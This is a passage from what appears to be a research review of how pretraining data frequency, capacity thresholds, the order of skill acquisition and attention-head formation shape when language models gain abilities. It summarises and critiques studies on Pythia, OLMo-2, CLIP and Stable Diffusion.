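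Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents cause the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then retrained it after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. This intervention is stronger evidence than any of the correlations with CLIP.

The models in that study are now old, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the later research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that failures on rare knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average.

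### Frequency in reasoning

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, multiplied more accurately when the numbers were common in its training data. Its accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between 23 and 24, although a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with either, however often each occurs in the data. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J was 78 points more accurate at multiplication on the most common tenth of the numbers tested than on the rarest tenth. For addition, which it had nearly mastered, the gap was 17 points.

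Even the rare numbers had appeared in the training data millions of times. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by and may explain part of the gap. Still, GPT-J clearly had no method of multiplication that worked equally well for all numbers.

Later studies separate recall from reasoning more carefully. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. They collected pairs of related phrases from test questions and answers, such as a phrase and its translation, and counted how often each pair occurred in the same document. They then tested whether the models gave higher probabilities to answers whose phrase pairs were more common. For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35, and the effect grew with model size. For translation, the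 correlation was not significant, yet larger models still translated better when the corpus contained more relevant phrase pairs. Relevant data therefore seems to help with translation without the models copying its phrase frequencies.

Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion for school mathematics, but on weak evidence. They treat a low correlation with the corpus as a sign of generalization, but a model that guesses would also have a low correlation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the mathematics problems.

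Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing simple mathematics that their models could do at least 80 per cent of the time. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. They estimated how much the probability of each answer would change if a given document had counted for more in training.

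For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in these documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The documents tended to show how to solve that type of problem. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, for example, they included code and textbook exercises with the formula. A document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for the others too, even when the numbers differed.

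Ruis and colleagues examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents with more influence. They think this is unlikely, because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps and those answers had little influence. If they are right, researchers who want to predict how well a model reasons should count demonstrations of a procedure, which can look completely different. Counting how often a question's numbers occur in the training data, as Razeghi and colleagues did, would miss most of these demonstrations.

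*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives some support to this separation of procedures from facts. Models that first trained on abstract, structured data, which contains no facts about the world, later learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics.

### What word frequencies can predict

Simple word counts can nevertheless predict some test scores very well. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four public corpora. They measured how well the word frequencies of each corpus matched those of ten tests, using a cross-entropy:

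−Σ Q(w) log<sub>2</sub> P(w)

Q(w) is the share of a test's words that are w, and P(w) is the corresponding share in the corpus. The value is low when the test's words are common in the corpus. On every test, models trained on a corpus with a lower value did better.

Kim and colleagues then directly varied the match between training data and tests. They ranked the documents in a corpus by how well their words matched those in a group of seven tests, then trained models on equal amounts of text from the best-matching 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent. On one corpus, average accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, with a correlation of −0.997. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

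This is good evidence that the choice of documents caused the gains, but not that the words themselves did. Documents that share a test's vocabulary probably also share its topics and style. The tests also suit a word-frequency measure, because the model chooses the answer it gives the highest probability. Kim and colleagues did not test whether word frequencies predict success on long problems that combine several skills.

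### Critical frequencies

The studies so far show gradual trends, whereas the toy experiments predict that a model learns almost nothing about a concept until it has enough examples. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found such thresholds by adding invented biographies to ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the people did not exist, the researchers knew exactly how often each fact occurred.

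A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographical facts when biographies made up 30 per cent or less of its training text, but it recalled 80 per cent of them when the share was 40 per cent. Larger models showed similar jumps. The loss also changed abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jumps.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. In this experiment, recall depended on a fact's share of the training data rather than how many times it appeared. Okawa and colleagues' experiment can't show which one mattered, because the two rose together.

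Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for a model's limited capacity. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A/M<sup>α</sup>, in line with the usual scaling laws. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by αA/M<sup>α+1</sup>, a gain that shrinks as the model grows. A unit spent on storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to the fact's frequency. An ideal learner therefore stores the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold:

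f<sub>threshold</sub> ∝ 1/M<sup>α+1</sup>

For the web text, α was about 0.283, so a model ten times larger should be able to learn facts 19 times rarer. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.152 instead of 1.283, which corresponds to facts 14 times rarer.

The theory also implies that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts overall, because each remaining fact then takes up a larger share of the text. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-parameter model. It recalled about 40 per cent of the facts in the full set when they kept a random 56 per cent of the biographies, but almost none when they kept 62.5 per cent.

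Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump for one simple skill, calculating slopes. They replaced every document about slopes in a collection of mathematical web pages with clean demonstrations of the calculation, then mixed the collection into ordinary web text. Small models went from failing to succeeding at new slope problems as model size or the share of mathematical text increased. This extends the finding beyond memorized facts, but only to one calculation with a fixed procedure.

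### Thresholds in real data

Such thresholds are harder to demonstrate in models trained on natural data. Gu and colleagues tested three families of open language models on 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata, using monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. This cut-off fell as model size increased, roughly following a power law. But a gradually rising curve would also cross 60 per cent at some point, so the result supports the predicted effect of model size without showing that the change is sharp.

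Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for thresholds in Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators. They chose 400 names in each of four groups and estimated how many training pictures showed each person or style. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name, measured how closely these resembled real ones, and used a statistical method to find the training-picture count at which the average resemblance changed most clearly. The table gives these counts for models trained on 2.3 billion and 5.85 billion captioned pictures.

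| Group | Versions 1.1 and 1.5 (2.3 billion) | Version 2.1 (5.85 billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 | 1.4 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 | 1.6 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 | 1.7 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 | 1.2 |

The ratios would be 1 if a model needed a fixed number of pictures, and about 2.5 if it needed a fixed share of the data. The actual ratios lie in between, but the models also differ in the component that reads the prompt. Verma and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the difference.

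The method assumes a jump exists and picks the best-fitting location for it. Human ratings give the resulting threshold some independent support. For 40 celebrities, people's judgements of whether the generated faces looked right agreed with the threshold 82.5 per cent of the time.

The exceptions show that counts can easily mislead. The generator could draw the actor Thandiwe Newton although the researchers had found only 172 pictures under that name. They later found 12,177 more under the spelling "Thandie". Another celebrity had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but only six showed her alone, and the generator failed to draw a good likeness. Verma and colleagues assume in their method that every picture of a person is equally useful, but this case suggests otherwise.

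### Sharp thresholds and smooth averages

Gu and colleagues' jumps could be consistent with the smooth trends that Udandarao and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues found, because those trends are averages over many concepts, and concepts can have different thresholds. Suppose that a model always fails on a concept below its threshold and always succeeds above it, and that the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 1,000,000 examples. Among concepts with 1,000 examples, a quarter are past their thresholds, so average accuracy is 25 per cent. With 10,000 examples it is 50 per cent, and with 100,000 it is 75 per cent. Average accuracy therefore follows a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although accuracy on any single concept does not improve gradually.

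The invented biographies share a sharp threshold because they all have the same format and are about equally hard to learn. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in real collections such as Wikipedia, which mixes simple facts with scientific theories. Counting errors would blur the jumps further. If 40 per cent of the documents counted as relevant are no help, as in Kandpal and colleagues' check, questions with the same count can have very different numbers of helpful documents.

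A straight line would also appear if a model learned every concept gradually, so the averages can't show whether thresholds are common in natural data. Researchers could find out by asking a model many questions about each of many equally common concepts. If thresholds are sharp, the model would get nearly all the questions right for some concepts and nearly all wrong for others, whereas gradual learning would give most concepts scores in the middle.

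Even clear thresholds of this kind would not show that abilities appear suddenly during training, because they describe models after training has ended.

### Models with secret training data

The developers of the leading models keep their training data secret, so researchers can count concepts directly only for open models. Kandpal and colleagues estimated the counts for GPT-3 from a smaller public corpus. Web datasets resemble one another, which gives some support to this approach. Across five text collections, the rankings of trivia questions by number of relevant documents had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Qu and Xie found that PMI from LAION-400M predicted errors almost equally well in a question-answering system built on OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is secret.

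Public counts can therefore suggest which concepts are rare on the web, and so where a closed model trained on web data may be weak. They don't cover private data, text the developer generated for training, or post-training examples. Any of these could lift a rare concept above a threshold without changing the public counts.

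## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

Toy models usually learn the parts of a composite task before they can do the whole. Testing whether a language model does the same requires checkpoints from throughout its pretraining, which few developers release. Most of the evidence therefore comes from two open model families, Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

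### A similar order in different models

Liu and colleagues propose an "implicit curriculum" hypothesis that skills emerge during pretraining in a compositional order that is much the same across models. They tested it on ten open models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. Four were OLMo models and four were Pythia. The other two were Amber, which trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training data leaned towards code.

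The 53 simple tasks include copying a string of letters, naming a country's capital, translating a word, working out who a pronoun refers to and doing short sums. In one of the 38 composite tasks, the model has to translate "hola" from Spanish into English and spell the result backwards, which gives "olleh". The prompts contained worked examples, and an answer was correct only if it matched exactly. In the main analysis, a task was considered to have emerged at the first checkpoint where a model's accuracy on it exceeded 80 per cent.

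Copying and simple pronoun questions came first. Changing a letter's case came next, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last or not at all.

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by when each model learned them and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average over 45 pairs of models was 0.81. The lowest value, 0.64, was between the smallest Pythia model and an OLMo-2 model about 30 times its size. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 despite their different training data.

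*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) finds a similar regularity inside the models. It tracks how many independent directions a network's internal activity uses on each task. In Pythia models, as in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, this number falls sharply at the start of training and then partly recovers. Ranking seven benchmarks by this number gives the same order in models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and nearly the same order at 2.8 billion.

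### Fixed and relative thresholds

How closely models agree on the order depends heavily on what counts as learning a task. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, which count a task as learned once a model reaches a certain share of its own best accuracy on it. The table shows the rank correlations for nine of the models.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
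|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the correlation drops because a relative threshold, unlike a fixed one, marks different levels of competence in different models. If the threshold is half of a model's best score, a weak model that peaks at 10 per cent on a task passes it at 5 per cent, when it can barely do the task, while a strong model that peaks at 90 per cent passes it at 45 per cent.

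However, fixed thresholds also produce some agreement automatically, because the tasks a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking. If two models failed to learn the same 30 of 90 tasks and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.69. Models of this size do fail many of the same tasks. For example, 12 of the 38 composite tasks end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero. The 0.81 correlation therefore partly measures which tasks are too hard for all the models. Recalculating it for only the tasks that both models learned would show how much they agree on the order.

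Small tests are another source of error. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guessed would have about a 2 per cent chance of scoring above 80 per cent on such a test, and about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 20 checkpoints. Requiring three successes in a row guards against such flukes, and the agreement was still high under that rule.

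### Components before composites

Liu and colleagues compared composite tasks with their components in 76 cases. In 54, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 it emerged before both.

Some of these exceptions may come from the design of the tests. All three composites that appeared before both of their components involve finding a first letter. In the component task, the model must give the first letter of a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it must give the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. Other composites have shortcuts. For example, a model asked to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the last letter can just give the first letter of the original word, without being able to reverse anything.

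The 54 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a composite counts as a success even if the model never learns it or learns it at the same checkpoint as its components. Widely spaced checkpoints make these ties more common. Liu and colleagues give a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

For the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters, checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart are nearly 5,000 training steps apart. The network that learned Lubana and colleagues' toy language went through two of its three transitions in about 1,000 steps. Checkpoints this far apart can show that translation appears well after copying, but not whether a composite ability appears at the same time as its last component, as Okawa and colleagues' formula predicts.

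### Predicting the curve of an unseen composite

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity on a task is related to when it learned the task. Each layer of a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers. For each task, they usually took one layer's list at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's learning curve without using the model's scores on that task, by combining the curves of the other tasks and giving more weight to those with similar averages.

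The predicted accuracies were off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves, which is 1 for a perfect match in shape, averaged 0.68 to 0.84.

When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, the mean error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points. They conclude that composite tasks share something that their components lack. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' evidence that combining skills is partly a skill of its own. But the squared correlation, which ignores the height of a curve, fell only from 0.75 to 0.69. The simple tasks could still predict fairly well when a composite task would improve, but not how accurate the model would be.

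Many of the composites are near-duplicates, which may explain part of the difference more simply. One of the best predictions, with a squared correlation of 0.99, was for translating French words into English and putting them in capitals. The tasks used to predict it included the same task for Spanish words. Removing the composites removes these near-duplicates along with any shared skill of combining.

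The method also can't predict a curve in advance. It needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, and it estimates accuracy at each checkpoint from the other tasks' accuracy at that same checkpoint.

### The product rule during training

None of these results tests the product rule. Under that rule, a composite skill can't be more accurate than its least accurate component, so it never crosses a fixed threshold before its components do. If two components are equally accurate, both must reach about 89 per cent before the composite reaches 80. But the composite can't come first under the rival rule either, where only the hardest component matters. Telling the rules apart would require comparing both predictions with the composite's accuracy at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues collected the scores for this, but no published study appears to have made the comparison.

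Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *From Copying to Composition*. They gave language models a puzzle with made-up words. Each prompt defines four endings, such as "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The model sees words for "small one", "small many" and "big one", then has to form "big many" with the new stem "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending of the closest example, "big one", answers "wug-or-um". The four combinations form a square with one corner missing, like a face of Okawa and colleagues' cube, except that the examples are in the prompt instead of the training data.

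On this puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model could copy the stem, give each ending separately and produce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of training tokens before it ranked the missing combination first. It beat chance at choosing among four answers only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it wrote the right form without a list of options only after about 3.6 trillion.

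Earlier, between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word "many" came to influence the model's answer more than the closest example did, although accuracy was still no better than chance.

The trillion-token delay counts against the product rule. If the model was close to perfect on every part, the rule predicts success on the whole at about the same time. A firm conclusion would require knowing the model's exact accuracy on each part, but the delay fits better with Ramesh and colleagues' finding that transformers have to learn to combine functions they already know.

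Of sixteen other series of checkpoints, four ended above Yang and colleagues' accuracy criterion for the puzzle, one partly met it and eleven fell short. In every successful run, the requested word had outweighed the closest example by the time accuracy rose above chance. Size didn't determine the outcome. Among finished models, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied the closest example, while a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model combined the endings.

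### From heuristics to the correct comparison

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, made the most direct comparison so far between small and large models. They studied questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model can answer these by recalling and comparing the two countries' areas, but it can also use a heuristic, such as choosing the country mentioned more often in its training data or the one named first in the question. Both heuristics give France here, but the right answer is Brazil.

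The researchers trained 163-million-parameter models on two passes through about a billion tokens of OLMo-2's training text. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so the researchers mixed in sentences that correctly compare two countries. At each checkpoint, they used a simple statistical model to predict the language model's choices from how often the training text had mentioned each country so far, the order of the names in the question, and the countries' true areas. They measured each factor's importance by how much accuracy the prediction lost without it. They asked every question with the names in both orders to distinguish a preference for a position from a preference for a country.

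| Comparison sentences, share of tokens | What determined the model's answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then true area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then true area within 1,000 steps |

The frequency heuristic peaked at step 200 and faded by step 1,000 in all four conditions. Whether the model then learned the task depended on the share of comparison sentences, with the threshold somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

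The researchers also varied how unevenly the text mentions countries. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. When they selected text that mentions all countries about equally often, the frequency heuristic became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they balanced the comparison sentences too. The correct comparison then appeared earliest and had the strongest influence. For questions about people's birth years, balancing the comparison sentences made more difference, perhaps because ordinary text mentions most people much less often than countries.

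In one run, Chan and colleagues checked for memorization by leaving a fifth of the 23,220 country pairs out of the comparison sentences. True area became about as important for the omitted pairs as for the rest, so the model had generalized to new pairs of known countries.

### The same phases in OLMo-2

The same sequence appeared in OLMo-2 models, which were trained without any added comparison sentences. All four sizes moved from the frequency heuristic to the position heuristic, and the 1B and 7B models kept using it. The 13B model began to use true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32B model after about 400 billion. The table shows percentage accuracy on country areas, where chance is 50%.

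| Training tokens | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 63 | 68 | 68 | 62 |
| 100 billion | 52 | 46 | 57 | 61 |
| 400 billion | 51 | 64 | 62 | 73 |
| 700 billion | 44 | 61 | 62 | 82 |
| 2 trillion | 52 | 58 | 70 | 83 |
| End of stage (4 to 5 trillion) | 61 | 65 | 74 | 85 |

Accuracy alone would not reliably identify these phases, because large countries tend to get more mentions and the frequency heuristic is therefore often right. The model with 7 billion parameters scored higher after 17 billion tokens than at the end of training, although it never learned to compare areas. Its accuracy fell when it switched to a heuristic based on position, much as the toy networks in *Swing-by Dynamics* first moved towards the right answer and then away from it.

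The largest model also learned the task gradually. Its accuracy rose from 60 to 82 per cent between about 200 and 700 billion tokens, or over nearly 60,000 training steps. In the small model trained with 0.1 per cent comparison sentences, the importance of true area rose steadily after it first appeared. The order of the phases transfers here, and the change from one phase to the next was gradual at both scales.

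Chan and colleagues tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, including the ages of universities and the earnings of films, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item. At the first checkpoint, how common a name was had the most influence on the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more common name is usually wrong. The model skipped some phases on some tasks, but the others mostly came in the same order.

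The first public checkpoints come several billion tokens into training, so they may miss the peak of the frequency phase. The researchers therefore retrained the smallest OLMo-2 model for its first 1,000 steps. At step 200, frequency was already the main factor in seven of the nine tasks.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives some independent support for the change from frequency to position. Early in pretraining, OLMo-2 7B switches from representing questions by the people they name to representing them by the order in which those people are mentioned.

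Gu and colleagues' theory of limited capacity could explain why the small models needed enough comparison sentences and the OLMo-2 models needed enough parameters, because it predicts that larger models can learn rarer facts. With their exponent of 1.283, a model with 13 billion parameters could learn from a share of relevant text about 275 times smaller than one with 163 million would need. This estimate is rough because the theory is about storing separate facts. Counting comparisons in OLMo-2's public training data would help test the explanation.

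Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show what causes the phases in large models. They changed the training data only for models with 163 million parameters and observed the OLMo-2 models without changing theirs. Balancing the mentions of countries also changed the topics of the text, which could have had its own effects. The study covers one type of task. It doesn't test separately whether the models knew each country's area, so it can't show whether they learned the parts of the comparison first.

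### Training on abstract tasks before text

In several experiments from 2026, researchers trained small language models on abstract sequences with no words in them and then on ordinary text, to test whether learning one skill early changes how fast a model gains others. Adding this short first stage takes less compute than repeating a large pretraining run.

The benefit of training on abstract data first depends on the kind of data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, small transformers that first trained on balanced brackets later reached 98 per cent accuracy at looking up values in a list, against 10 per cent without this training. Other abstract data helped more with arithmetic. Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit, so it depended on the structure of the data. In language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, abstract data equal to 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the training tokens was enough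 to improve on standard pretraining.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, measured the effect on Liu and colleagues' tasks. They trained a model with 254 million parameters to write the next step of formal proofs, using 247 rules of logic, and then trained it on 100 billion tokens of web text. The model needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text than an identical model without the logic stage to reach an average accuracy of 80 per cent on 17 tasks. Its final accuracy was 87 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the model without the logic stage, 80 per cent for one first trained on brackets and 77 per cent for one first trained on sorting and similar tasks. Loss on ordinary text was almost the same, at 2.40 with the logic stage and 2.41 without it.

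The logic stage seems to have changed the speed of learning more than the order. The orders with and without it had a rank correlation of 0.80, and the correlations for all pairs of models ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. These figures appear to cover only tasks that both models learned, so shared failures can't inflate them as they can in Liu and colleagues' study. But each correlation is based on only 10 to 15 tasks, Cheng and colleagues trained each model only once, and some of the tests have six questions or fewer.

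Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested whether training on abstract data before text affects one type of composite task, answering questions that require several steps of reasoning. The abstract data simulated a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first one removed, and the model had to work out the stack's final contents. They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on this data, then on text, and finally fine-tuned them on the questions. The stack training raised scores by up to 3.9 points out of 100 but didn't lower the loss on text.

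The gains were mainly on questions where each step needs the previous answer, with no consistent gain on questions that compare or merge separate facts. When the researchers replaced the memory's stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, the models did worse than those with no abstract stage.

Timing was equally important. The stack stage helped most at the beginning, less in the middle of pretraining and not at all after it. Okawa and colleagues' formula can't explain this, because it assigns a component the same usefulness whenever the network learns it. Shinnick and colleagues suggest that early abstract training influences everything the model learns afterwards. They tested only small models, so the effect of timing could differ in large ones.

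Late training can still add a composite ability if the training data exercises that ability directly. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.7-billion-parameter model on various kinds of text, then tested it on their puzzle with made-up words. A billion tokens of ordinary passages that define a term and later use it made no difference. Synthetic documents that define word endings and then include exercises in combining them taught the model to produce the missing form. Other exercises, which the researchers made from real documents, taught models to follow new meanings for labels but didn't help with the puzzle.

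## What changes inside a language model when an ability appears

Test scores at successive checkpoints show when a language model gains an ability, but not what changed inside it, so researchers have compared models just before and just after an ability appears. Many of the changes they have found are in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

### Attention heads and the repetition task

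Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every token, a head gives a weight to that token and to each one before it. The weights add up to one, and the head combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern. An untrained head spreads its weight almost evenly, while a head with a sparse pattern puts nearly all of it on a few tokens.

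*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a repetition task in which the prompt is "1 ... 9 1 ... 8" and the right continuation is 9. Two attention heads in different layers can solve it. The first, a previous-token head, attends to the token just before the current one, so each token carries a record of the one before it, and the 9 carries a record of an 8. At the final 8, the second head, called an induction head, attends to the token whose record matches, which is the 9, and copies it into the prediction. The method works for any repeated sequence, including one that never occurred in training.

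### Induction heads and syntax

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads form abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, in models of many sizes. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The amount by which their loss on the 500th token of a passage was lower than their loss on the 50th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

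One-layer transformers normally form no induction heads and show no such improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small trained models took away much of their ability to use earlier text. The researchers did not try this on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at the same time as the improvement.

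In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar sequence in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. Some of its heads learn to put their weight on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads formed during a brief period of training, and the model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones jumped soon afterwards. The timing was consistent across three training runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights.

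When the researchers penalized attention between related words throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability did not happen. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, although the penalty may also have disrupted other uses of the same attention.

More training steps usually mean more data, so either could cause such jumps. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes and keeping each model's best checkpoint. The syntactic heads appeared over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Some of the abruptness therefore seems to depend on how much data a model needs to find a pattern, and would remain however long the model trained.

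### Finding the moment of emergence

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the moment an ability appears in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten training runs of each size with different seeds. They counted an ability as present when the model's most probable next token was the right one. If the last of a run's 154 checkpoints passed this test, they used binary search to find the first that did. The search takes about eight tests, but it works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it, which they checked.

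All ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters learned the repetition task, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Similar jumps occurred on three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out that "Mary" should follow "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

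These jumps are in probability, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain them. But most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a rise over several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

Runs with different seeds differ mostly in particular abilities rather than overall quality. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the source of most of these runs, found that average accuracy was similar across seeds, with only two outliers among the 50 runs. But two runs of the same model size agreed only moderately on individual questions. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so the runs can't show which determines when an ability appears.

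Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each main test, which is a serious weakness. In the repetition task, the correct answer, 9, also follows 8 in ordinary counting, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model copied it. When they tried several repetition prompts, only seven of the ten largest models could answer all of them, although all ten had passed the original test. The same model also learned to answer different prompts at different times, so accuracy averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually than the probability of a right answer on any one of them.

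### How chance can produce a jump over model size

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show how variation between random seeds can make an ability seem to appear at a particular model size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

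Suppose training runs succeed 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the time at three increasing model sizes, and that successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score zero. The average score over many runs rises steadily with size, from 18 to 45 to 72 per cent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64 per cent chance of seeing the score jump from zero to 90 per cent and stay there. Plots like those of Wei and colleagues usually have only one model at each size, so some of their thresholds may be partly due to luck.

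The addition task also had a real threshold. No run succeeded below a certain depth or width, and successful runs appeared suddenly above it. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single run per size would probably have overestimated it.

To test larger models without pretraining each from scratch, the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of pretrained Qwen2.5 models, then trained the models further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, 80 runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above that level. The split remained when the researchers measured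 loss instead of accuracy. The groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, a much narrower ability than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test.

Baherwani and colleagues connect this variation to training time. If an ability appears at a random point in training, but earlier on average in larger models, more of the larger models will have it when training ends. This would link jumps during training to jumps over model size. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained their addition models until the models had mastered problems of the lengths used in training, and some still failed on longer ones.

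### Larger models and more regular timing

Larger models don't always learn earlier. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks, including the one with John and Mary. On that task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. They used many examples per task but only one run of each size, so the largest models could have learned slowly because of their random seeds.

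Some changes also happen at very regular times. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predict when induction heads begin to form from the number of sequences in each training step, B, and the number of tokens per sequence, C:

steps ≈ e<sup>13.26</sup> / (B<sup>0.37</sup> C<sup>0.62</sup>)

For Pythia, which was trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 390 steps for induction heads to form. The formula doesn't include model size, but it fits models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the timing barely changed across three random seeds. Induction heads may form at such a regular point because nearly all text contains repeated phrases, while other patterns are useful less often.

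Some evidence points to late, abrupt changes in longer training runs. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted the heads that retrieve information from earlier text in an OLMo-2 model. The count stayed near 100 for about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. The result comes from one run, with checkpoints about 86 billion tokens apart on average, and counting heads does not test an ability.

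### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

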